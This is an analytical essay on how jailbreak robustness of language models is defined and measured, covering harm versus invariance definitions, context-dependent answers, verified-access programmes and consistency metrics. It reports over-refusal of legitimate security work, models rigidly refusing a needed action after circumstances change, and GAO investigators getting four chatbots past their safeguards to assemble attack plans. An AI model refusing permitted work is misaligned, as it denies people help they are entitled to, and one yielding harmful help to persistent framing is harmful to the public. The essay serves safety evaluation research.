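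OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that the model scored 0.868 on hateful content, down from 0.943 for GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI investigated and found that the low score came from requests to translate text containing disallowed content. Its policy allows such translations. A faithful translation of a hateful leaflet is itself hateful, but a historian or a content moderator may need it.

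The reverse also happens. "Yes, the second one" is a harmless sentence, unless the question was which of two mixtures would explode.

So H must depend on the prompt as well as the response, and in practice it usually does. The judge in Chouldechova and colleagues' formula receives the original prompt, and both graders that score GPT-5's responses during training receive the prompt too. "Meaningful facilitation" is likewise a comparison between what the user could do before and after reading the response.

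This weakens the case for ignoring the input. Rando and colleagues argue that jailbreaks need no bound because harm doesn't depend on the prompt. If harm does depend on the prompt, then changing the prompt can change whether a given response is a failure, just as replacing the cat with a dog changes the correct label. Their argument is strongest for the most dangerous material, such as working instructions for making a nerve agent, which are dangerous after nearly any prompt that doesn't already contain them.

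Defenders of invariance can handle the repetition case easily. Han and colleagues call jailbreaking "a failure of invariance", and repeating a text on request is not such a failure, because a request to repeat a text has a different intent from a request to write it. It should be compared with other requests to repeat that text. A model that complies with all of them is consistent, and we can judge this without deciding how harmful the text is.

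Invariance also restores a loose bound on the attacker, who may submit only rewrites of a given request. When the aim is scientific understanding, Rando and colleagues recommend studying narrow, well-defined problems, such as jailbreaks limited to a fixed-length prefix. A fixed list of translations or ciphers would seem to work equally well.

However, "same intent" has no formal definition either, so that reply replaces one vague term with another. A condition on rewrites also doesn't cover an attacker who retrains the model, or a harmful response to a prompt that isn't a rewrite of anything. Someone worried about consequences will care about those cases as much as any other.

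### How the two definitions relate

Neither definition implies the other, as long as "behaviour" includes the decision to help or refuse. Each of the five invented models below is given a harmful request and the question about dogs, first in plain wording and then as role-play.

| Model | Harmful request | Question about dogs | Never harmful? | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious of role-play | refuses, refuses | answers, refuses | yes | no |
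| Grants everything | helps, helps | answers, answers | no | yes |
| Open to jailbreaks | refuses, helps | answers, answers | no | no |
| Refuses everything | refuses, refuses | refuses, refuses | yes | yes |
| What developers want | refuses, refuses | answers, answers | yes | yes |

A model that refuses every request satisfies both definitions, so both need a separate requirement that the model be helpful. Yuan and colleagues make the same point about safety, and they add the requirement by multiplying safety by helpfulness.

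How the two definitions relate depends on what B, the model's behaviour, includes. If B includes tone, a model that refuses a request politely in English but with a lecture in Japanese is inconsistent, even though it has done no harm. If B includes only whether the output is harmful, a model that never produces harmful output is always consistent, because B always has the same value, and the output definition is therefore stricter.

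The converse holds only if the model behaves correctly on the plain wording, which is the reference condition from the previous section. Under that condition, the two definitions agree completely for harmful requests and their rewrites.

Real models fall short of both, and a little arithmetic shows how far apart the measurements can be. Suppose testers put each harmful intent in several forms, including the plain one, and record only whether each response is unsafe. Let u be the union rate and a the share of intents that get an unsafe response in every form. The model is inconsistent on an intent when some forms fail and others don't, so

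share of intents handled inconsistently = u − a

Since a can't be larger than the failure rate on plain wording, the two measures nearly coincide when that rate is close to zero. If a model refuses almost every plainly worded harmful request, nearly every jailbreak is both a harmful output and an inconsistency. Such low failure rates are increasingly normal for well-known kinds of harmful request. OpenAI reported in the GPT-5 system card that its recent models handled its standard set of disallowed requests almost perfectly.

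The measures can differ when plain requests often succeed. In the figures given earlier, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a union rate of 27.8% and a rate of 14.9% on the original English, so the share of intents it handled inconsistently could be anywhere from 12.9% to 27.8%.

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a test that came close to the extreme case. SecureBio, an independent group, gave an early variant of the model a set of biology-related requests about evading screening. With the separate programs that check for dangerous biology switched off, the model rarely refused. Refusal rates don't measure how useful its answers were, but comparing its responses to different wordings of the same request would probably have shown few failures, because there were few refusals to overturn. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied a variant that refused every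 request.

Variants with the full production safeguards had refused throughout. Whether the output definition was met therefore depends on whether one tests the model alone or the whole system. There is a good reason to test the system, since users receive only what it lets through, but output filters have trouble with encoded text.

The system may also take account of who the user is. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, the company trained the model to refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk. So two people can send Astra the same prompt and, by design, get different responses.

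## The view that the right answer depends on context

OpenAI's stricter treatment of flagged users fits the third view, that the correct response depends on who is asking and in what circumstances. On this view, a model must give the same answer to every rewrite of a request, but it must also change its answer when someone adds a detail that matters.

Some details change the answer without changing what the asker wants. A dog owner who asks which foods are safe and mentions that the dog has kidney disease still wants to feed it safely, but needs a different list. Other details affect whether the model should help at all. Someone who asks how to get into a car without the key has an urgent reason if they add that a child is trapped inside on a hot day, but probably shouldn't get an answer if they add that the owner is away on holiday.

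A stated profession, purpose or emergency may be true, or it may be a pretext to disguise a harmful request, and the words are the same either way.

In the earlier notation, each intent z had one correct behaviour, b\*(z). On this view, the correct behaviour is b\*(z, k), where k stands for the circumstances, including who is asking. If b\* changes with k, a model that ignores k will make mistakes, however consistent it is.

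### The opposite failure in image classifiers

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, describe this mistake precisely. An ordinary adversarial example changes the classifier's answer while the true label stays the same. An invariance-based adversarial example changes the true label while the classifier's answer stays the same. If O(x) is the label people would give an image x, the altered image x\* has to satisfy

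f(x\*) = f(x), O(x\*) ≠ O(x) and ‖x\* − x‖ ≤ ε

O(x\*) must also be a real label, so scribbling over the image doesn't count. In one example, changing 20 pixels turns a handwritten 3 into a 5, but an excessively invariant classifier still labels it 3.

Tramèr and colleagues argue that no choice of ε can prevent both failures. For an image of a 3, let ε\* be the size of the smallest change that would turn it into another digit. Some larger changes still leave the image a 3, because distance is a poor guide to what people see. If developers set ε below ε\*, the classifier may still fail on those larger changes. If they set it above ε\*, they train the classifier to ignore a change that makes the image a different digit.

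A better measure of distance would solve the problem, but finding a perfect one is provably as hard as the original task of classifying the images. If a measure always put images of the same digit closer together than images of different digits, you could label any new image by copying the label of its nearest labelled neighbour.

To test the argument, they altered 100 handwritten digits automatically, borrowing strokes from similar-looking images of other digits, and asked 40 people to label the results. They also altered some digits by hand. When each pixel's value could change by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, at least 70% of the labellers agreed on a digit different from the original for 37% of the automatic alterations and 88% of the handmade ones.

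Classifiers built to resist ordinary attacks did worse on these images than a classifier with no defence. At a limit of 0.3, the undefended classifier agreed with people on 33% of the images whose label had changed, while a network trained by Mądry and colleagues' method agreed on none. Tramèr and colleagues also trained networks against increasingly large changes, and found that the more robust a network was in the usual sense, the more often it missed a change of digit.

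One of the classifiers had a mathematical proof of at least 87% accuracy on the standard test images under any change of up to 0.4. Consistent with the proof, it gave the original label to 96% of the 100 automatically altered images. But it agreed with the human labellers on only 63% of them, and on 12% of the handmade images. The proof was correct, but it assumed that no change within the limit could alter the right answer.

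This result doesn't refute the intent-based definition, which has no ε. If every rewrite in the set preserves the correct behaviour, a model can be invariant to all of them and still respond to all other changes. But if researchers use a proxy for sameness of intent, it may allow changes that alter the correct behaviour. The proof about distance also suggests that a perfect proxy will be hard to find. If a program could sort prompts perfectly by the behaviour they call for, a model could handle any prompt by copying its response to a reference wording in the same class, so writing that program would be about as hard as building the well-behaved model.

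### A test in which the safe action changes

Choi and Kwon (2026) tested language models for the same failure in *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks*. They gave each model a scenario with a fixed list of possible actions, then repeated the scenario with a short "situational update" that changed which action was right. Suppose an AI agent, a model that can act on other software, notices heavy activity on a company's file server at the time of a scheduled backup. Waiting for a human to review it is sensible. If a monitor then shows that the process is encrypting thousands of files, waiting is harmful and the agent should stop the process.

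In both versions, the person running the server wants to keep the files safe. So the update changes k but not the intent or the surface form, and a definition with only z and c does not include k.

Choi and Kwon use these measures:

- *Static accuracy* is the share of scenarios in which the model picks the right action before the update.
- *Situational robustness* is the share in which it picks the new right action after the update.
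- The *brittle safety rate* covers only the scenarios that the model got right before the update, and is the share of these in which it then sticks to the old action.

The last can be written as a conditional probability, where M is the model's choice and a₀ the action that was right originally:

BSR = P( M(after) = a₀ | M(before) = a₀ )

A model that ignored every update would score 100%, however accurate it was at the start. A combined index, the harmonic mean of static accuracy and situational robustness, is low if either is low.

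They took 351 scenarios from PacifAIst, a set of multiple-choice dilemmas for AI systems. Of these, 126 involve a conflict between the system's survival and human safety, 125 concern limited resources, and 100 let the system pursue its goal by deception or evading oversight. For comparison, they prepared 200 ordinary commonsense questions in the same way. A language model wrote the updates, and people who checked a sample found that 94.3% had the intended effect on which action was right.

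The table gives the brittle safety rate for all 12 models, in per cent.

| Model | Safety dilemmas | Commonsense questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 16.2 | 15.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 17.2 | 8.4 |
| Grok 4.20 | 18.2 | 11.9 |
| Nemotron Super 120B | 19.1 | 11.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.8 | 10.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 27.8 | 20.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 35.9 | 16.0 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 35.9 | 11.5 |
| Phi-4 14B | 35.9 | 15.5 |
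| Llama 3.3 70B | 38.0 | 22.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.8 | 15.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77.6 | 21.8 |
| Mean | 32.4 | 15.1 |

Every model was more rigid on the safety dilemmas, although the difference for Qwen3-32B is too small to mean much. Good scores before the update did not guarantee good scores after it. On the resource dilemmas, average static accuracy was 93.8%, the highest of the three categories, but situational robustness was only 63.2%, the lowest. All 12 models had a static accuracy above 90% on these dilemmas, yet their brittle safety rates ranged from 13.7% to 90.0%.

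Choi and Kwon then had a language model classify 121 written explanations of wrong choices from 11 of the models. Ten of those models acknowledged the update every time, so they hadn't missed it. Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest, acknowledged it in only 59% of cases. In 76% of the explanations, the model rejected the required type of action regardless of the circumstances.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 dismissed the update as invented or manipulative in 67% of its 21 explanations, which the other capable models almost never did. Choi and Kwon say this could be healthy suspicion, since an unsupported update looks much like an attempt to manipulate the model. They think it is more likely an overreaction, partly because Claude never showed such suspicion on the commonsense questions. That is weak evidence, because people have little reason to lie to a chatbot about a commonsense question, so a sensibly suspicious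 model would show the same pattern.

The answer key is also disputable. In one scenario, the updated "right" action was to run a hidden process to save an important research result, and Claude refused, saying that acting covertly would betray trust. Many people would want an AI system to refuse. Choi and Kwon acknowledge that someone who favours firm rules could read such refusals as principled. The test is more convincing for cases like the file server, where hardly anyone would defend waiting.

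Choi and Kwon wrote 24 cases of that type, with readings from sensors and monitors in place of bare assertions, and used them to test safety filters. Three filters that were given only the proposed action caught none of the 24 harmful choices, because "log it and wait" looks harmless. One of the three, a language model with a fixed policy, also blocked 6 of the 24 correct interventions. A fourth filter, which was also given the sensor readings, caught all 24 harmful choices and blocked no correct ones. Choi and Kwon treat that result as an upper limit, since a real filter may not have such complete information. The test is small, but it shows that a filter needs information about the circumstances as well as the output to recognise harm.

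### Over-refusal

Over-refusal is a more familiar form of excessive invariance, in which a model's behaviour stays the same despite a change that ought to matter. For example, a model that has learned to refuse requests about killing people may also refuse to explain how to "kill" a computer process, which only means stopping a program.

*XSTest* (2023) introduced a widely known test for this. It has 250 safe prompts of ten types, many of which contain alarming words, and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. Testers report both the share of safe prompts a model refuses and the share of unsafe prompts it answers. A model that refuses everything or answers everything therefore gets the worst possible score on one of the two measures.

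The contrast is the reverse of a jailbreak test. A jailbreak test changes the wording and keeps the intent, while XSTest keeps some of the wording and changes the intent. A model has to do well on both to show that it responds to what people want. (Rewording alone can also cause over-refusal, so the two tests overlap a little.)

The original XSTest study attributed over-refusal to models' sensitivity to particular words. Llama 2, a model from 2023, refused many of the safe prompts. Without its standard instructions, it refused fewer but still a substantial number. Adding an instruction to be careful made models safer on the unsafe prompts but also more likely to refuse the safe ones. *CourtGuard* (2026) predicts that judges will disagree with few of XSTest's labels, and that these disagreements will mostly involve prompts that are safe but touch on a sensitive subject such as privacy.

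XSTest is fairly easy to score because its safe prompts are safe whoever sends them. In professional work, whether a request is safe often depends on who sends it. A demonstration that a software flaw can be exploited is routine for a security tester but also valuable to a criminal. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) acknowledges that the safeguards on the company's generally available models "block most cyber work" for this reason. So in October 2026 a leading company was still deliberately refusing many legitimate requests, and it said it was also still trying to reduce mistaken blocks on ordinary secure programming.

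### Claims that nobody can check

Anyone can claim to be a security tester, so letting testers say what they do helps only while few people who mean harm make the same claim. Suppose 1,000 people ask how to exploit a particular flaw, and 10 of them mean harm. If 400 of the honest askers say they are testers, and only one of the 10 lies, then about 0.25% of those who make the claim mean harm, compared with 1% of all askers, so the claim is good evidence of honest intent. Once people learn that the claim gets an answer, all 10 will make it. The share then rises to about 2.4%, and the claim becomes a slight reason for suspicion.

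False claims are only one way to get past a model's safeguards. *Artificial Intelligence*, released in November 2026 by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's investigative agency, shows how limited those safeguards can be. It describes covert tests of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026, using a bombing scenario on two of the platforms and an attack on the electrical grid on the other two. GAO's prompts set off safeguards on all four, including refusals, removed content and suspended accounts. Its investigators got around them with common techniques and, in less than 12 hours per platform, obtained information that could help someone plan and carry out an attack. They used research, surveillance and interviews with experts to check whether the plans were feasible. The information wasn't new, but the platforms assembled it in hours, while GAO thought the work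 would otherwise take weeks or months.

*AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026), a commentary on the full report, adds details of the design. GAO randomly assigned the platforms to scenarios, and its investigators posed as ordinary people with limited knowledge of AI. They began with prompts from published research, which failed on every platform, and then improvised in response to what each model wrote. They had planned to stop after 24 working hours without a useful result.

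As the title of the commentary suggests, Brinsa reads the tests as evidence that users can lie to safety systems. The tests show that four widely used systems detected something dangerous, but people who kept trying could still get them to comply. GAO did not publish its techniques, so it is unclear whether false claims about identity or purpose were what worked. With one scenario per platform, the tests also can't show how often such claims would succeed.

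### Checking who the user is

OpenAI and Anthropic now let some users prove who they are before asking for help with security work, so part of the evidence about intent comes from the account instead of the prompt. In the invented example, suppose 300 of the honest testers and one of the 10 attackers pass such a check. About 0.3% of verified users then mean harm. That share stays low even when everybody knows about the check, provided it is hard to cheat.

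OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how verified access can change a model's responses. OpenAI asked for a working demonstration of a publicly known flaw. By default, GPT-5.5 declined and offered defensive help, or the system flagged the chat. With verified access, the model wrote the demonstration but still declined to try the attack on a live system. A more permissive version, GPT-5.5-Cyber, agreed to try it. OpenAI says it trained that version mainly to refuse less, without aiming for a large gain in skill, so the differences reflect decisions about whom to help far more than differences in ability.

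OpenAI has since moved to newer models and renamed the programme Daybreak. According to an OpenAI support page, individuals need a paid plan, proof of identity and a physical security key, which makes it harder for someone else to use their account. The lower level, Daybreak Blue, reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but users need Daybreak Red to get fewer refusals on the stronger Astra. Approved users may still get a refusal if a request seems abusive or too ambiguous.

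Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three levels.

| Level | Work it covers | Who may apply | Default user limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Investigating incidents, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Organizations and individuals | None |
| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks to test a system's defences, and tools for them | Organizations | 75 |
| Specialized Access | Authorised testing of critical systems such as power grids | Organizations | 25 |

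Individuals show a photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. A company that wants Red Team Access for its own staff must provide evidence of its security programme and the team's experience, and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Anthropic reviews applications for the highest level together with the US government. It normally keeps data on how members use the models, to help it detect misuse. At every level, Anthropic prohibits extortion, physical damage and any request with a stated malicious purpose.

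Identity is still only indirect evidence of intent. A qualified tester can attack a system without permission, and a thief can take over a tester's account. The checks can also go wrong. OpenAI reports that it removed access from some Daybreak Blue accounts after correcting a fault in its verification process. Verification also leaves out some people with honest purposes. OpenAI doesn't accept anyone under 18 or offer Daybreak in every region, and Anthropic excludes free accounts.

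### The reply from the invariance side

Defenders of invariance can accept these programmes. They need only say that a model should respond to circumstances it can verify and ignore framing it can't. Let v be what the system has established about the user and the situation by some means other than the user's own words. The condition becomes

B(g(z, c), v) = B(g(z, c′), v) for all surface forms c and c′

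where an unsupported claim counts as part of the surface form. A verified tester and an unknown user may then get different responses to the same prompt, but neither can get a different response by changing the story around it.

Choi and Kwon concede much of this reply. They point out that their updates reach the model like any other user input, so a model with good defences against manipulation could score badly on their test. Making models quicker to accept updates might also make them easier to deceive, so they warn against it without separate testing for that risk.

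Ignoring unverifiable claims makes sense, though, only when a false claim would get the user dangerous help. No one can verify that the dog has kidney disease, but the model should still take it into account, because an owner who lies about it gains no dangerous help.

A model also shouldn't ask for proof of claims that count against the asker. If a user admits to planning a robbery, the model should refuse help it would otherwise give. Nor should it need proof of age to be more careful with a user who appears to be a child. IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests* describes an investigation, published in March 2026, for which the Centre for Countering Digital Hate and CNN set up accounts for 13-year-olds. Eight of the ten chatbots they tested helped to plan violent attacks. The chatbots should have refused those requests from users of any age, but for many other requests the stated age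 alone is a good reason for more care.

The remaining requirement is one-sided. An unsupported claim may reduce the dangerous help a model gives, but never increase it. This is weaker than invariance, which forbids changes in either direction. It also creates a problem in emergencies, when there is no time to verify anything. For the child in the hot car, the model can avoid the problem by telling the user to call the emergency services and, if the child is in immediate danger, to break a window well away from the child. A rescuer needs this advice, and a thief would learn very little from it.

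The security tester's request has no such answer, because the demonstration that proves the flaw is real is also what an attacker wants. The one-sided rule requires the model to withhold that demonstration from an unverified tester, even if the tester's explanation is true.

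## How sameness of intent and consistency of behaviour are measured

To test whether a model ignores framing, researchers need pairs of prompts that differ in framing but not in anything that should affect the response. If a rewrite accidentally makes a harmful request harmless, a model that refuses the original and answers the rewrite is behaving well, but the test will count this as a failure.

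Researchers cannot observe intent directly, so they compare things they can observe, such as the meaning of the two texts or the usefulness of the answer.

### Human raters

Researchers who attacked translation programs faced this problem before chat assistants were common. *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (Michel, Li and colleagues, 2019) criticised earlier work for largely ignoring whether an altered sentence kept its meaning. Without that check, changing "he's very adversarial" to "he's very friendly" counts as a successful attack, because the translation changes too. The paper proposed counting an attack as successful only if it preserves the meaning of the input and destroys the meaning of the translation.

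Two people rated how similar each pair of sentences was in meaning, from 0 (completely different, or one sentence is nonsense) to 5 (essentially equal, and both are well formed). A third person decided when they disagreed.

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) used human raters in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* to check two prominent attacks on programs that label reviews as positive or negative. Both attacks replace words with supposed synonyms until the label changes. One of them turned "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The program changed its label from positive to negative, which was reasonable because the new words had changed the meaning.

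The raters scored how strongly they agreed that the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Morris and colleagues required an average of at least 4. The two attacks received 3.28 and 2.70.

Human ratings measure whether two texts mean the same thing to a reader, and the results depend on how the question is worded. Morris and colleagues warn that people asked only whether two sentences are "similar" may say yes because just a few words differ. Raters also can't see why someone wrote the prompt. Even texts with exactly the same meaning can require different responses. For example, replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the right answer for a program that has to tell modern English from Shakespeare's.

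### Similarity scores

Human rating is slow and expensive, so researchers often use a formula instead. Michel and colleagues compared three formulas with human ratings of 900 pairs of French sentences. The best, chrF, counts the short runs of characters that two sentences share. Its correlation with the ratings was 0.586, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. BLEU, a more widely used formula that counts shared words and phrases, reached 0.415. Even chrF therefore left about two-thirds of the variation in the ratings unexplained.

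Embeddings are meant to capture meaning better. An embedding is a list of numbers that a program assigns to a text, so that texts with related meanings get similar lists. Researchers usually compare two lists by their cosine similarity, which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction. Researchers then choose a threshold and treat every pair of texts above it as equivalent.

Embedding similarity reflects vocabulary as well as meaning. *Similarity between Units of Natural Language* (2022), a thesis, reports that most of the similarity measures tested scored paraphrases lower when they used very different words than when they shared words. This bias is serious for jailbreak research because a disguised request may share almost no words with the original.

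The threshold is also hard to set. *Evaluating Autoformalization Robustness via Semantically Similar Paraphrasing* (2025), a study of mathematical statements, takes cosine similarities of 0.62 to 0.78 as a sign that paraphrases kept their meaning. Morris and colleagues, who chose their thresholds by asking people, required 0.98 between whole sentences and 0.9 between swapped words. These numbers come from different embedding models, so they aren't directly comparable, but the wide gap suggests that a threshold means little until someone has checked it against human judgement.

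The choice of threshold can decide a study's result. When Morris and colleagues tightened the thresholds for one of the attacks and added a grammar check, its success rate on five datasets fell from 85–95% to 5–15%. The meaning thresholds caused most of the fall, since removing only the grammar check barely changed the new rates. Human ratings of how well the meaning was preserved rose to about 4. Much of the attack's apparent success had come from changing what the reviews said, though some of the lost attacks may have been valid, because a strict threshold also rejects good paraphrases that use unfamiliar words.

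### Entailment and model judges

Mutual entailment is a test based more on logic. Two texts pass if each follows from the other, which means they are true under the same conditions. "The dog is asleep" and "The dog isn't awake" pass, but "The dog is asleep" and "The animal is asleep" fail because the second doesn't imply the first.

Mutual entailment isn't the same relation as paraphrase. Among the sentence pairs examined in *Paraphrasing, textual entailment, and semantic similarity above word level* (2022), some had both relations and others had only one, and pairs with mutual entailment had a slightly higher average similarity. Testing for mutual entailment also suits statements better than requests, which aren't true or false. For example, the vet role-play and the plain question about dogs serve the same purpose, but neither entails the other.

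Researchers can avoid some of these limits by asking a language model whether two texts mean the same thing or serve the same purpose. They can make the instruction as specific as they like, but the answer depends on how well the model applies it.

*Guarding the Meaning* used a small model, Qwen 1.5 4B, to decide whether paraphrases were faithful, and tested it on sentence pairs that people had already rated. If a human score of at least 4 out of 5 counts as equivalent, 64% of the pairs the model accepted were equivalent, and it found only 57% of all equivalent pairs. Accepting a pair only when the model was at least 98% confident raised the first figure to 92% but cut the second to 6.5%.

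Larger models probably do better, but the trade-off between lenient and strict filtering matters for any judge. A lenient filter lets in rewrites with a different intent, which can make a model look inconsistent when it isn't. A strict filter may keep only the most obvious paraphrases, which may be the ones a model is least likely to get wrong.

### Rewrites designed to preserve meaning

Another approach is to rewrite prompts with a method that should preserve meaning, which reduces the need to check the results. In back-translation, a program translates a prompt into another language and then back. The result keeps only what survives both translations. Translation programs don't refuse harmful text, so the hardest requests stay in the test.

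Translating a prompt into another language and back sometimes introduces mistakes or returns almost the same sentence. Zhou and colleagues used languages very unlike English, such as Japanese and Finnish, and accepted a result only if its character-level similarity to the original was between 0.30 and 0.88. This range excludes near-copies and gross failures but can't detect a change of meaning. By the same formula, "Which foods are safe for dogs?" and "Which foods are bad for a dog?" have a similarity of about 0.87, so the second would pass as a paraphrase of the first. Zhou and colleagues therefore had a model check the intent of each rewrite separately.

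Letting a language model write the paraphrases has similar problems. *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026) includes an audit of 400 such paraphrases, written under an instruction to keep every number and the correct answer. Thirteen changed the numbers, six broke off in mid-sentence, and eight were identical to the original. These errors distort a consistency test in both directions, because a changed number can change the correct answer and an identical paraphrase tests nothing. The audit also found paraphrases that did part of the calculation, for example by giving the number of pen pals remaining instead of the numbers needed to calculate it.

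*LGMT* (2026), a method for testing logical reasoning, offers a stronger guarantee. Suppose a model must decide whether "I own a car" follows from "My car has four wheels". The seemingly harmless change of "car" to "vehicle" in the second sentence breaks the inference, because the vehicle might be a quad bike. LGMT instead translates the problem into a logical formula, changes the formula by rules that preserve its truth, and translates the result back into English. The guarantee covers the formula but not the translation back into English. The method is also of little use for ordinary requests, most of which have no obvious logical formula.

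A reversible encoding gives the strongest assurance that a prompt's intent is unchanged, because decoding it returns exactly the original text and nobody has to judge whether the two versions match. But the model may be unable to read the encoding, and an ordinary user would have little reason to use one.

### Checking the answer against the original goal

Researchers can also check whether the answer to the rewritten prompt would help with the original goal, however different the two prompts look.

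Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026) developed a strict version of this check in *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models*. They looked at 322 step-by-step responses to harmful requests from five collections and found that about 95% of the requests were for a working procedure. A procedure with a wrong step may be useless, yet many judges accept it because it sounds right.

Their system splits a response into steps and searches the web for evidence that each is correct and relevant. It also checks the order of the steps where order matters. A language model then scores from 0 to 1 how well someone could achieve the original goal by following the response, and any score above 0.25 counts as a success. On three of four public benchmarks, the system rejected 22.1% to 51.0% of sampled responses that earlier judges had counted as successful jailbreaks.

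The system also makes mistakes. Wu and colleagues tested it on 154 responses in which models had deliberately given a wrong answer that sounded harmful, and it accepted 42.2% of them. It did better than five other judges, which accepted between 57.1% and 95.5%, but nobody had separately confirmed that every response was wrong.

This method tests intent by holding the goal fixed and ignoring the wording. Its main weakness is that a useless answer has several possible explanations, such as the rewrite losing the intent or the model understanding it but making a mistake. A refusal leaves no answer to check. Even a useful answer doesn't prove that the intent survived, because a harmless question can also produce information that would help with a harmful goal.

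Researchers must judge sameness of intent against the original goal, not the model's original answer. *Hallucination-R1* (2026), a study of factual questions, found that a model can start to favour a wrong answer when someone rewords the question without changing its meaning. If researchers treated different answers as proof of different intents, they would discard every such case, and every model would appear perfectly consistent.

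### How good paraphrases drift

All the approximate methods allow the drift described earlier. Each step in this chain is a reasonable paraphrase:

1. Which foods are safe for dogs?
2. Which foods can dogs eat?
3. Which foods will dogs eat?
4. Which foods do dogs find hard to resist?

Chocolate belongs in the answer to the last question but not in the answer to the first. So "has the same intent as" isn't transitive if researchers judge it by whether one text is a good paraphrase of the other.

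A series of rewordings can change the meaning of a text even when each one passes a test for sameness. One cause is that words have several senses. *Synonymy = Translational Equivalence* (2020) gives the example of "accusation", "charge" and "cost". The first two can mean nearly the same, and so can the last two, but an accusation isn't a cost. The other cause is that a test may allow a small difference at every step, and ten small differences can add up to a large one.

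The entailment test should avoid this in theory, because mutual entailment is transitive. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) uses the test to group a model's answers by meaning, and notes that the program applying it makes some errors and accepts some pairs that aren't quite equivalent. The groups are therefore not strictly well defined, but the paper reports that this caused no noticeable trouble in practice.

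Repeated paraphrasing doesn't inevitably make a text's meaning drift. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (2025), models repeatedly paraphrased their own output. Similarity to the original text dropped at the first step and then, for most models, held steady or declined slightly. But the experiment used general texts, and a harmful request can become harmless through a change too small to show up in a similarity score.

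A test can limit drift by comparing each rewrite with the original as well as with the previous version. *PADBen* (2025), a benchmark for programs that detect AI-written text, makes both comparisons. *A Multi-cascaded Model with Data Augmentation for Enhanced Paraphrase Detection* (2019) instead stops counting two texts as paraphrases when the chain connecting them has too many links. Comparison with the original is safer, but two rewrites within a given distance of the original can be up to twice that distance from each other. The test should therefore compare the model's behaviour on each rewrite with its behaviour on the original prompt.

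### One model in two roles

In *Guarding the Meaning*, the same small model wrote the paraphrases and judged whether they were faithful. This is circular. A model that can't tell "safe to eat" from "won't kill the dog" may write the second as a paraphrase of the first and then approve its own work. Its approval shows that the model is consistent with itself, which is much less than showing that the meaning survived. (The researchers also used two sets of paraphrases that people had written and checked, which don't have this problem.)

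Zhou and colleagues used one model to judge both whether a rewrite kept the prompt's intent and whether the response was harmful. They warn that if this model tends to miss harm in indirect language, it may make the same mistake about the prompt and the response. They call for a separate judge to repeat the intent check.

Using different models for the two jobs helps, but models are often trained on similar data and may make the same mistakes. It is better to have people check a random sample of the pairs, including some the judge rejected. The researchers should then report the results separately for each kind of rewrite, since a judge may be reliable on paraphrases but poor on role-play.

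### Five measures of consistency

To summarise a model's behaviour across a set of rewrites, most safety researchers compare a judge's verdicts on the responses. They do this because a count of shared words treats any rewording of a response as a change, a limitation that *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) acknowledges.

Suppose n harmful intents each appear in m surface forms. Let F(i, c) be 1 if the model gives an unsafe answer to intent i in form c, and 0 otherwise. The most common measures are these:

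- The *mean rate* is the share of all n × m prompts that get an unsafe answer.
- The *worst single form* is the highest rate for any one form, or max over c of (1/n) Σᵢ F(i, c).
- The *union rate*, as before, is the share of intents that fail in at least one form, or (1/n) Σᵢ max over c of F(i, c).
- The *mixed share* is the share of intents that get an unsafe answer in some forms but not in others.
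- *Group-level accuracy*, also used earlier, is the share handled correctly in every form. If every intent is harmful and any safe response counts as correct, this is 1 minus the union rate.

The second and third formulas use the same operations in a different order. The worst single form averages over intents and then takes the maximum over forms, so it describes an attacker who must use the same form for every request. The union rate takes the maximum over forms for each intent before averaging, which describes an attacker who can try every form on every request.

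The difference can be large. For example, a test might put each of ten harmful intents in five forms, giving 50 prompts. In four of the forms, the model gives an unsafe answer for one intent, a different one each time, and in the fifth form it gives none. The mean rate is 8%, because four of the 50 prompts get an unsafe answer. The worst-form rate is 10%, because each of the four forms fails on one intent in ten. The union rate is 40%, because four of the ten intents get an unsafe answer in at least one form.

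The first row of the table shows this case, and the other two show what happens when all the failures fall on the same intent.

| Pattern of failures | Mean | Worst form | Union | Mixed | Group-level accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four forms fail, each on a different intent | 8% | 10% | 40% | 40% | 60% |
| Four forms fail, all on the same intent | 8% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 90% |
| All five forms fail on the same intent | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0% | 90% |

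The mean and the worst form can't distinguish the first two patterns. The mixed share is the most direct measure of inconsistency, but it gives a perfect score to the last model, which fails on the same intent every time. A report should therefore give at least the union rate, the mixed share and the rate on the original prompt.

Some studies use other names for these measures. The "label flip rate" in *Guarding the Meaning* is the share of original texts for which at least one paraphrase gets a different label. With only two labels, this equals the mixed share, because any set with mixed labels must contain a paraphrase whose label differs from the original's.

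Maloyan measures consistency as the average probability that a model's decision stays the same after a small change to its input. Maloyan proves that a model's vulnerability to attacks confined to such changes is at most 1 minus this score. The bound doesn't cover translations or role-plays, which change far more of the text.

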